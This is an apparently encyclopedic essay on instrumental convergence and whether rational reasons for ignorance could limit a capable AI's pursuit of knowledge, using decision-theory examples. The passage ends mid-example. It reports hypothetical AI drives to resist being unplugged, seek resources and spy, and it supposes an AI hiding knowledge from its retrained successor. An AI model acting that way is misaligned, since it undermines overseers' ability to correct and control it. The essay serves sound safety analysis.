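# Whether rational reasons for ignorance could restrain a capable AI's search for knowledge

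## What is the claim that almost any capable agent would seek knowledge?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals (goals pursued because they help achieve something else). For example, a person who wants a boat and a person who wants to retire early both have reason to save money. On this basis, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a sufficiently capable AI system would try to stay in operation, stop others from altering its goals, gather resources and improve its own abilities, whether its designers had given it the goal of curing malaria or of making paperclips.

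Knowledge usually appears on the same list, since an agent that knows more about its situation tends to choose better, whatever its goal. A theorem in decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, seems to support this. It says that free information, meaning information that takes no resources to obtain, store or process, never lowers the expected result of a decision. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes cases in which a rational agent does better by not knowing something. How much those cases matter for AI depends on how strong the original prediction was, and the two writers best known for it worded it differently.

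### Two statements of the thesis

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Nobody has told it to protect itself, but it can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get more computing power, because that would improve its play.

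In this early version of the claim, knowledge is mostly self-knowledge. A system that can rewrite its own software would benefit from an improvement every time it used it, but a careless change that altered its goals could do equally lasting harm. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, that such a system would therefore have reason to understand itself in detail before changing anything. He later widened the claim in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), writing that such systems would be motivated to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". Even the chess robot would want money for chess books and tutors.

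Omohundro also argued in the talk that a self-improving AI would, in the limit, behave as an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a value, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. This matters here because the theorem on free information holds only for agents of roughly this kind. He reasoned that an AI able to inspect its own design would have reason to remove weaknesses such as circular preferences, including weaknesses that no competitor had yet exploited, so long as the repair did not take too many resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could travel in circles for ever, using up time and fuel and ending up no better off.

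The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and worded it more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. People file their tax returns without any drive to do so, because failing to file would cause trouble that interferes with almost anything else they want.

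Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but we can still say something about its intermediate aims. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

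Bostrom's claim covers many agents and a wide range of goals, but not every possible mind. He adds that even when the reasons apply and the agent recognises them, its behaviour may be hard to predict, because a very intelligent agent may reach the same intermediate aims in ways that do not readily occur to people.

### Bostrom's passage on knowledge

Bostrom discusses the pursuit of knowledge as part of cognitive enhancement, the improvement of an agent's own rationality and intelligence. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals, so he expects many types of agent to want better reasoning. He adds that "for similar reasons, agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information." The qualifications "tend to" and "many kinds" make this claim milder than the version people often repeat. Bostrom spends much of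 the discussion that follows explaining where the tendency stops.

An agent that does not value understanding for its own sake has no reason to acquire facts that will never bear on its goals. Bostrom is also less persuaded than Omohundro by the argument from exploitable weaknesses. In principle, a clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone and may save some effort. Likewise, an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need to know the subject itself.

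Another limit is that learning takes time and effort, and the knowledge takes up storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The exceptions so far would not lead an agent to turn down information that was both free and relevant, but the remaining ones could. An agent might have a final goal that involves being ignorant of certain facts. It might also face incentives that come from "strategic commitments, signaling, or social preferences", and for these Bostrom refers back to an earlier passage on why an agent might change its own final goals. He imagines an agent that misses out on good deals because possible partners cannot trust it to keep its side. It could gain by making keeping its word a final goal and letting the partners verify the change. It might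 also alter its goals to impress others who can observe them, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. Bostrom suggests that an agent's knowledge can be subject to the same pressures as its goals, since what others can see of it, or care about in it, affects how they treat the agent.

He writes that people are often subject to all of these, and that they live in environments where being able to commit, to signal, and to satisfy others' wishes about what one knows can matter more than simply understanding more.

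Bostrom states the prediction without hedging for one kind of agent. Its goals are fairly unbounded, so that more is nearly always better, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one. Cognitive enhancement might give such an agent a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a rational agent in that position would value it very highly. For less extreme agents, Bostrom does not settle how the tendency weighs against its exceptions.

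### The value of information

In a footnote to the sentence about information, Bostrom refers to the standard measure of the value of information. This is the expected result of deciding after learning something, minus the expected result of deciding without learning it.

An oil company makes a convenient example. It has to decide whether to drill at a site where it puts the probability of oil at 0.3. Drilling pays 100 if there is oil and loses 50 if there is none. Not drilling pays 0. With nothing more to go on, the expected result of drilling is

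0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) = −5,

which is worse than 0, so the company stays away and gets 0.

Now someone offers the company a free test that is always right. In three cases out of ten the test finds oil, and the company drills and earns 100. In the other seven it finds none, and the company does not drill and earns 0. The expected result is

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30,

and the value of the test is 30 − 0 = 30. The company should take it at any price below that. In the seven dry cases the test merely confirms what the company would have done anyway. The whole gain comes from the three cases in which the result changes the decision.

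Few real tests are always right. Suppose instead that the test has a fixed probability of being correct, whether or not there is oil. The company breaks even on drilling when it estimates the probability of oil at one third, so it will drill after a favourable report only if the report raises its estimate above that.

| How often the test is right | Probability of a favourable report | Probability of oil after a favourable report | Value of the test |
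|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.63 | 17 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 52% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0 |

The test in the bottom row carries some information, since a favourable report raises the probability of oil from 0.30 to 0.32. But that is still too low to justify drilling, so the company would ignore the report, and the test is worth nothing to it. As the tests get worse, their value falls to zero and stays there. No test in the table has a negative value, and according to the theorem no test could.

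### Why free information never hurts

The best-known proof comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good meant to solve a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse named Eclipse. One can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that fact and many others. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, anyone should prefer to bet on the figure that rests on more evidence. Good answered that the expected result of acting on more evidence is at least as high as that of acting on less.

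The proof relies on the fact that an agent can always ignore what it learns. After any test, the oil company can still stay away whatever the report, as it would have done without the test. It also has new plans to choose from, such as drilling only if the report is favourable. Adding plans cannot make the best available plan worse.

The same argument can be written in symbols. Let f(j, k) be the contribution of act j in the cases where the test gives result k, which is the probability of k multiplied by the expected payoff of act j given k.

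- An agent without the test must choose one act for all results, so the best it can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). Call the act that achieves this j*.
- An agent with the test can choose a separate act for each result, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).
- For every result k, maxⱼ f(j, k) is at least f(j*, k), because j* is one of the acts available. Adding up over all the results gives Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

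With the perfect test, drilling contributes 30 in the cases where the result is "oil" and −35 where it is "no oil", while not drilling contributes 0 in both. Drilling whatever the result gives −5, so the best single act is not drilling, which gives 0. Choosing the better act for each result gives 30 + 0 = 30. The two values are equal only when one act is best whatever the result. Skyrms likewise says in *The Value of Knowledge* that the informed decision is strictly better if there is any probability that the information may affect it.

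Others had reached the theorem, or something close to it, before Good. The statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954. Around the same time, David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as useful as another to every possible decision-maker, and the theorem follows easily from his result. Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that were published only decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

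Ramsey's version uses a graph with the probability of oil along the bottom and, above each probability, the company's best expected result if it believes that probability. The line is flat at 0 up to a probability of one third, then climbs straight to 100. A line that never bends downward, like this one, is convex. A test replaces the company's single estimate with a spread of possible later estimates that average out to the original. The 80 percent test moves the estimate up to about 0.63 with probability 0.38, or down to about 0.10 with probability 0.62, and the average is still 0.3. On a convex line, the average height over such a spread is never less than the height at the average estimate. Here the heights are about 44.7 and 0, their weighted average is 17, and the height at 0.3 is 0. The difference of 17 is the value of the test, as in the table.

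The theorem also requires little of the learning itself. Good's proof assumes that the agent learns some proposition for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that only shifts the agent's probabilities, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms dropped nearly every assumption about what causes the change of belief. The agent need only regard the change as real learning, in the sense that its present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to hold afterwards. This covers cases where the agent observes nothing and only thinks about the problem. For a machine, the theorem therefore applies to further computation as well as further data, provided that the computation is free.

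### What the proof assumes

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* observes that the theorem is false without restrictions, and Skyrms spells out several conditions it needs. The proof uses Savage's version of decision theory and fails in at least one rival version. The agent must be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act given those beliefs. The act of finding out must also not disturb the thing being investigated. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, but lights it early to check that it is dry.

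In the footnote where Bostrom states that the value of information is never negative, he names two further idealisations and says that they often fail in the real world. One is that knowledge has no final value, so the agent neither values nor dreads it for its own sake. The other is that "agents are not transparent to other agents".

The proof depends heavily on the second assumption. It compares a company that tests with one that does not, and uses the same payoffs of 100, −50 and 0 for both. That is reasonable if the company only has to deal with oil and rock. But the owner of the land might see the survey crew arrive, guess that the company now knows something, and ask a different price or look for another buyer. The payoffs would then have changed because the company looked. Ignoring the report would not restore the old ones, because an agent that disregards what it has learned still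 cannot make everyone else behave as though it had never learned it.

Writers on advanced AI often have in mind agents that can observe, bargain with and threaten one another. Near the end of his paper, Bostrom grants that when a superintelligent agent cannot rule out the existence of others as powerful as itself, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. He adds that these considerations may qualify his examples in important ways.

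He does not say how large those qualifications are. An agent might avoid learning one particular thing, such as a rival's final offer, while still learning about chemistry, markets and the rival's computer systems. Or the exceptions might be much broader, if the agent could avoid the harmful fact only by avoiding whole subjects from which it might infer it. Narrow exceptions would only slightly weaken the prediction that capable agents will gather knowledge, but broad ones could make it wrong about the agents that matter most.

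## Does information that never hurts give an agent reason to gather it widely?

The theorem on free information guarantees only that such information is worth at least zero, so nearly every fact in the world could still be worth exactly zero to a given agent. The oil company in the earlier example gains 30 from a perfect test for oil but nothing from a free course in Portuguese grammar. Broad knowledge-seeking means gathering information across many subjects because much of it may prove useful, whatever the final goal. To justify that, information on many subjects would have to be worth more than the resources needed to get and keep it, and this would have to hold for agents with very different goals. The theorem doesn't establish either condition.

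### When an observation is worth having

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to tell from a diagram of a decision which facts could be worth knowing. The diagram shows the decision, whatever the agent is trying to maximise, and everything else that matters, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. An arrow into the decision means the agent observes that item before deciding. A fact has value if adding an arrow from it to the decision raises the best result the agent can expect.

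Their example is a program that predicts the university grades of new students:

race → high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy ← predicted grade

The program's decision is the grade it predicts, and it maximises accuracy. It observes each applicant's high school and gender. In this imaginary group of students, gender has no effect on education or grades, so it cannot improve the prediction. The high school can, because it affects a student's education, which in turn affects the grade. Race also affects the grade by influencing which school a student attends, but it adds nothing once the program observes the school. If the program could not observe the school, race would be useful for the prediction.

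The formal test uses a property called d-separation. Two items are d-separated when something blocks every path between them in the diagram. An observed link in a chain blocks a path, as the high school does between race and grade. So does a point where two arrows meet, if the agent has observed neither that point nor anything it leads to. Earlier researchers had shown that a fact has no value if it is d-separated from the results the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that if a fact is not d-separated from those results, knowing it improves the agent's result for some way of filling in the diagram's numbers.

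In ordinary terms, the fact must bear on something the agent cares about, the agent must still have a decision that can affect that thing, and the fact must add to what the agent already observes. These conditions exclude a great deal, but meeting them only means that a fact could have value. The oil test that was right 52 percent of the time meets them but was worth nothing. The conditions also don't measure how large the value is or subtract the resources needed to find out.

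### From one decision to many subjects

The grade predictor has a use for facts about schools but not for facts about shipping. An agent would need a different sort of goal, or different circumstances, to have reason to learn about both.

An agent has more reason to gather information widely if its goal is open-ended. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind would only delay the milk. By contrast, an agent that wants to make as much money as it can always has another decision to make and another market to understand. The sea squirt that digests part of its brain is at the opposite extreme, since it has few decisions left for information to improve.

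Even an agent with a limited goal may keep gathering information. Bostrom considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again in case the first check was wrong. Each check removes less doubt than the last, but an expected utility maximiser will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do. Its search has no natural limit, though most of what it learns is about paperclips. The example also depends on the checks not requiring the agent to give up anything it cares about.

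Uncertainty about future needs gives an agent a reason to learn about other subjects too. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the oil company will someday face a decision in which a certain geological fact is worth 30. The expected value of knowing it is 0.03. If reading and storing the fact costs 0.01, the company gains 0.02 on average by learning it now. A general-purpose AI system that takes on whatever work people bring it could be in this position for an enormous number of facts.

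The last premise is that information becomes easy to find and store. Bostrom argues that as technology matures, resources become so easy to acquire that even slight gains justify acquiring more, and the same reasoning applies to data. But when information is easy to find, it is also easier to wait until it is needed. If the oil company can look up its geological fact when the need arises, at a cost of 1, it will probably never have to pay. Its expected gain is then (30 − 1) ÷ 1000 = 0.029, compared with 0.02 from learning the fact in advance. Learning facts in advance makes sense when they may be unavailable later, when finding them would take too long, or when the agent would not otherwise realise there was anything to look up. For example, a company that has never heard of earthquakes won't consult the earthquake records. This last case is a good reason to learn a little about many subjects,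 but a weaker reason to learn everything about each of them.

Bostrom's special case, the agent about to become the first superintelligence, meets these conditions unusually well. It always has more decisions to make, almost any subject could bear on what it does, and it has nobody more knowledgeable to consult. Even so, Bostrom's reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technology undeveloped include having no use for it and finding that it would require more resources than it is worth. Both reasons could also apply to knowledge.

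### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a forerunner of *Agent Incentives*, used the term "observation incentive" for a positive value of information and presented it as a way to determine what information a system wants to obtain. Gallow is wary of this kind of language. Calling an agent "incentivised" to get something can mean either that having it would help the agent or that trying to get it would be rational, and people often argue for the first and then assume the second. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he has no plans to become one because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

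A common reply is that learning such things would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about what the agent wants. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't settle this. But the time and energy needed to find a fact are physical quantities, and when they fall, the agent has more left for other uses. For most goals, this makes the drawbacks of learning smaller. An agent that disliked searching, or had extremely valuable uses for every spare second, would be an exception.

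Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction and adds the question of how far an agent would go. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore thinks that those who predict catastrophe have to show that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that the leading arguments fail to show this. The prediction about knowledge is easier to support, because an agent can read widely without wronging anybody, so ordinary scruples would not prevent this. Those scruples might well rule out the spying and breaking in that Omohundro also expected.

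Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. On the usual view, an agent has a reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin argues that an act promotes a goal only by comparison with some other act, which must always be named. If promoting a goal meant making it more likely than doing nothing would, then doing nothing could never promote a goal. Yet in Sharadin's example, a job applicant who is certain to get the job so long as he does nothing clearly promotes his goal by doing nothing.

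He applies this to physical resources. Acquiring an extreme amount of them would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none, but often no better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million.

The argument carries over fairly easily to knowledge. The person buying gum does better if they know where the shop is, but no better if they also know the history of chewing gum. One could object, as with the 32 paperclips, that a little more information nearly always helps a little, since the street might be closed or the dollar might be counterfeit. That is often true, but such reasons to learn more are tiny. Sharadin suspects that reasons which hold for nearly every goal are usually extremely weak, and almost any drawback outweighs a very weak reason to learn something.

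### Agents with randomly drawn goals

Another way to test the prediction is to draw an agent's goals at random and work out what it would rationally do. Gallow does this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He gives every complete way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent and have the same average, so the model favours no outcome in advance.

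For any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other. But when she has three or more acts to choose from, and the numbers assigned to worlds come from a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts with more predictable results. An act that could lead to many worlds gets an average of their numbers, which tends to be middling, while an act that leads to one world can score very high or very low. In many simple cases she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because with different desires she would make choices that she now likes less. She also tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she accepts one, only one of her possible plans takes the first prize, and all the others wait.

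Gallow finds no such tendency towards cognitive enhancement. He suspects that enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee what an improved Sia would choose.

Gallow does not work out the case of simply learning a fact, but his assumptions can be applied to it. Suppose Sia has two possible acts, and a free test would tell her which of two equally likely states the world is in. If she doesn't care whether she took the test, the theorem holds. Half the time she would want a different act in each state, so the test is worth something to her, and the other half she is indifferent to taking it. But in Gallow's model Sia may care about anything, including whether she took the test, so two worlds that differ only in that respect get unrelated values. If those values are drawn from a normal distribution, she takes the free test about 58 percent of the time. With ten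 equally likely states instead of two, she takes it about 85 percent of the time. So free information has an advantage even when the agent's likes and dislikes about learning are as strong as any others it has, and this advantage grows as the information becomes more detailed.

Most agents people have in mind care much less than Sia about whether they learn something before acting. An agent that wants paperclips has no particular reason to care whether it read the manual first. A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* made a similar objection, arguing that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Dropping the independence assumption this way makes Sia more like the agent in the theorem, which never turns down free information for its own sake.

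Another reader pointed out that nearly all of Sia's best plans could begin with the same move even if Sia were equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. The reader imagined an agent that makes small changes to the world over a million steps and could spend an early step on technology that makes every later change larger. The reader argued that most goals would favour doing so. Gallow replied that he did not know, because more plans might begin that way, which favours the move, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which counts against it. The reader then changed the example so that the agent knows every result in advance and has the same number of choices either way. Learning could be an opening move of this kind only in the original example, because an agent that already knows every result has nothing to learn.

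### Newer work on power

Recent writers have mostly discussed power, treating knowledge as one form of it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts information among the things that increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. He replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, using decision trees and randomly drawn goals. He finds some truth in the claim that agents with most goals have reason to pursue power, but proves that no general measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, we could not predict which option an agent would choose without knowing its goals.

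Information that an agent can get without giving anything up only adds to its possible plans, so no agent in Tarsney's framework can rank having it below lacking it, whatever its goals. Information that requires giving something up is harder to rank. An agent that spends a week studying instead of trading gains some possibilities and loses others, and whether that is better depends on what it wants. Tarsney thinks that the usefulness of power is a more reliable guide to what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If some body of knowledge offered a way to such power, agents with very different goals would have reason to seek that knowledge, which agrees with what Bostrom says about the first superintelligence.

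Thorstad is more doubtful about this kind of proof, and concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, if one option leads to a copy of everything another leads to, plus more, then at least as many ways of assigning rewards favour the first option as the second. Since shutdown leaves an agent nowhere to go, the theorem suggests that most agents would avoid it. Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to go there. But if a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to whether agents will choose it.

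An agent in the Dreamland example has many options but doesn't need to know anything about the world outside Dreamland. Having many options therefore gives an agent a reason to learn only about the things those options affect.

### How strong the presumption is

The case for learning is strongest when an agent still has a decision to make and can easily find out something that might change it. The sceptics' arguments have little force in this case because they mostly concern the time and resources learning takes, competing aims, and information beyond what the goal requires. We should expect almost any competent agent to seek the information unless it has a special reason not to.

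An agent with a short task has little reason to explore subjects with no obvious use, but one with open-ended goals, uncertain future tasks and search that takes very little effort has a reason to learn something about most of them, though it may leave the details until it needs them. The AI systems that Bostrom worries about most are of this second kind. Even for them, a typical fact with no obvious use has very little expected value, so a small harm from knowing it would make ignorance the better choice. To keep such an agent from learning widely, there would have to be such harms across a great many subjects, or a few harms so large that the agent avoided everything that might lead to them.

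## When is a rational agent better off not knowing?

Learning something true can leave anyone worse off in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely and is deciding whether to go out. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go. If it then turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in.

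This is bad luck, not an exception to the theorem on free information, which concerns averages. Someone who can find out whether it is raining expects about 9.3, compared with 8 for someone who can't. In a real exception, the agent would expect beforehand that learning will make things worse on average. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, considers whether a rational agent would ever pay to avoid free information. *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of teaching slides from SIPTA, a society that studies imprecise probability, traces such cases to a false premise in the theorem.

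Four premises matter most for a capable AI. The agent must maximise expected utility using a single set of probabilities. It must not care about ignorance for its own sake. It must be able to trust itself to use the information well later. Other agents must behave the same way whether or not it learns.

### Agents with more cautious rules

An expected utility maximiser obeys what Savage named the Sure-Thing Principle. In Savage's story, a businessman is thinking of buying some property just before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. He should therefore buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

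Pettigrew derives the theorem from the principle that if an agent will be content to have learned, whichever result it gets, then before it knows the result, it should be content to learn.

Some philosophers think a rational agent may break the principle, because it may care about safety in a way that averages don't capture. The best-known theory of this kind is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) applies to gathering evidence. The agent values an option by starting with its worst possible outcome, then adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. An ordinary expected utility maximiser uses the chance itself as the weight. A more cautious agent might use the square of the chance, so that an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of a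 quarter.

In one example, an agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets, without knowing which, and must choose between two ways of awarding the prizes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky option | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The risky option pays $1,090 on average, so an expected utility maximiser who values money in proportion to its amount would take it. The cautious agent starts from $0, then adds a 99 percent chance of at least $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of a further $1,000, with both chances squared:

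0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.10.

This is less than a certain $1,000, so the agent prefers the safe option.

Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. If it is, the risky option gives a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,000, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, so it would switch to the risky option. Accepting the information therefore has the same results as taking the risky option from the start, which the agent currently values at $990.10, so it would pay almost $10 to stay ignorant.

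Other theories share this problem. As Campbell-Moore and Salow explain, Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that any theory that permits violations of the Sure-Thing Principle will sometimes imply that an agent should refuse free information, assuming the agent foresees its later choices and cannot bind itself to make different ones. They argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, even an agent that wants only accurate beliefs can have reason to avoid evidence. They leave open whether this makes avoiding evidence respectable or counts against the caution. Philosophers are still developing Buchak's theory, most recently Easwaran in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026).

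An agent might also have no idea how likely something is. It might then use a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise, and choose the act whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a sealed envelope contains either a red card or a black one, with no evidence about which. The agent may bet on heads, winning 3 if right and losing 2 if wrong. Because the coin is fair, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so the agent takes it.

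A truthful assistant who has seen the coin and the card offers to say whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the coin shows heads exactly when the card is red, so the probability of heads becomes the earlier probability of red, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the same is true with black in place of red. After either answer, in the worst case the agent is certain to lose 2, so it would turn down the bet and get 0, which is less than it can expect if it doesn't listen.

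Researchers call this widening "dilation". In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even information relevant to what it is trying to predict.

A developer might give an AI a cautious rule like one of these for fear of rare disasters. But the AI could usually avoid the harm without refusing to learn. After the assistant has spoken, the agent can still bet on heads as it planned, and the safe lottery option still pays $1,000. The agent loses only because its own rule leads it to change its mind. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent avoids this difficulty if it practises resolute choice, which means making a plan in advance and sticking to it. An AI with good self-control could do this. It would also have a motive to change the rule, because anyone who knew about the rule could charge the AI for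 keeping quiet, and Omohundro argued that an agent has reason to remove such exploitable weaknesses. We should therefore expect this exception only in an AI whose rule is both cautious and hard for it to override.

Evidential decision theory, on which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, raises a different problem. Pettigrew describes a result by Michael Nielsen (2024) that identifies which theories in a large family always favour free information, and evidential decision theory is not one of them. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing a thousand. An evidential agent leaves the thousand, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If the agent looked inside the closed box first, its choice would no longer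 be evidence about the contents, and it would take both boxes. A predictor that foresaw this would have left the closed box empty, so the agent prefers not to look. An AI could reason this way however intelligent it was. But the harm here depends on another party adjusting to what the agent will know, and such adjustments can also hurt ordinary expected utility maximisers.

### Wanting not to know

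The standard example of a final preference for ignorance is a passenger on the way to a mystery play whose taxi driver threatens to reveal who did it unless he gets a large tip. The passenger may rationally pay, because the play is worth less to someone who already knows the ending. Someone who declines a free medical test because they would rather not live with the result may have the same kind of preference.

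Greater intelligence or better self-control wouldn't remove such a preference. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a very intelligent agent could have it, and an agent that protects its final goals would protect this one too. Whether we should expect an AI to have it therefore depends almost entirely on how people built and trained the system. A developer might, for example, train an assistant to treat reading other people's private letters as bad in itself. But most goals, such as making money or curing malaria, don't include a wish to remain ignorant.

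Such a preference usually concerns something specific. The passenger doesn't want to know how the play ends but is happy to know when it starts and which seats have a good view. They may even want to learn which taxi drivers like to talk, so that they can avoid hearing the ending. Only a dislike of knowledge in general would discourage learning in general, and a developer who wanted a useful system would have little reason to give it one.

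### Distrusting one's later self

An agent may also refuse information because it expects to use it badly. Economists have studied this mainly in people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models someone who can consume something now that may do harm later. The person doesn't know how serious the harm would be but can find out for free.

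Here is an example of how this can make learning unattractive. Someone decides on Monday whether to find out how harmful a cigarette is, and on Tuesday whether to smoke it. Smoking it would give them pleasure worth 4 on Tuesday and harm on Wednesday that is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Each day, they count everything that happens on later days at half its value.

On Monday, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so halving both doesn't change which is larger. The pleasure of 4 is less than even the smaller harm, so the person hopes not to smoke. On Tuesday, the pleasure counts in full but the harm only by half. If they have learned nothing, the expected harm of 10 feels like 5, and they resist. If they have learned that the harm is 6, it feels like 3, and they smoke. If they have learned that it is 14, they resist, as they would have without knowing. From Monday's point of view,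 then, it is better not to find out, because learning the harm can only change their decision by leading them to smoke when the harm outweighs the pleasure.

Carrillo and Mariotti treat the choice as a game between the person's successive selves. When the person can't commit to future behaviour, each self may stop learning at some point even though more information is free. In their model, Carrillo and Mariotti find that every equilibrium with this kind of strategic ignorance is better for the selves than the one in which they learn everything. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no self could gain by changing its own choice alone.)

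People can also use ignorance to give in to temptation. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of participants chose to ignore free calorie information, which led those at risk to eat significantly more calories. The paper's explanation is that people who give extra weight to the present also want to avoid feeling guilty. The experiment shows that people turn down free information relevant to a decision they are about to make, but not that doing so was good for them.

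A capable AI with stable goals and good self-control would not have the smoker's problem, because its Tuesday self would want what its Monday self wanted. But an AI that expected its developers to change its goals might regard the retrained system much as the smoker regards their Tuesday self, and prefer that system not to have certain knowledge. Even then, it could learn the facts, use them before the change, and avoid keeping a record of them.

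The theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, and even an agent whose goals never change may lack that certainty. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without it can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

How much doubt it takes to make a test not worth having depends on how much a mistake would lose. The oil company in the earlier example gains 17 on average from a test that is right 80 percent of the time. If it read every report backwards, drilling after the bad ones and staying away after the good ones, it would lose 22 on average. The test is still worth having if the chance of reading it backwards is below about 44 percent. If reading it backwards led to an average loss of 1,700 instead, that threshold would fall to about 1 percent.

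A subtler failure can occur when an agent observes something imprecisely. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson with four equally likely positions, which we can picture as the numbers 1 to 4 around a dial with a single hand. The agent sees the hand so unclearly that it can rule out only the number opposite the true one. It may bet that the number is odd or that it is even, winning 4 if right and losing 6 if wrong. Before looking, it turns down both bets.

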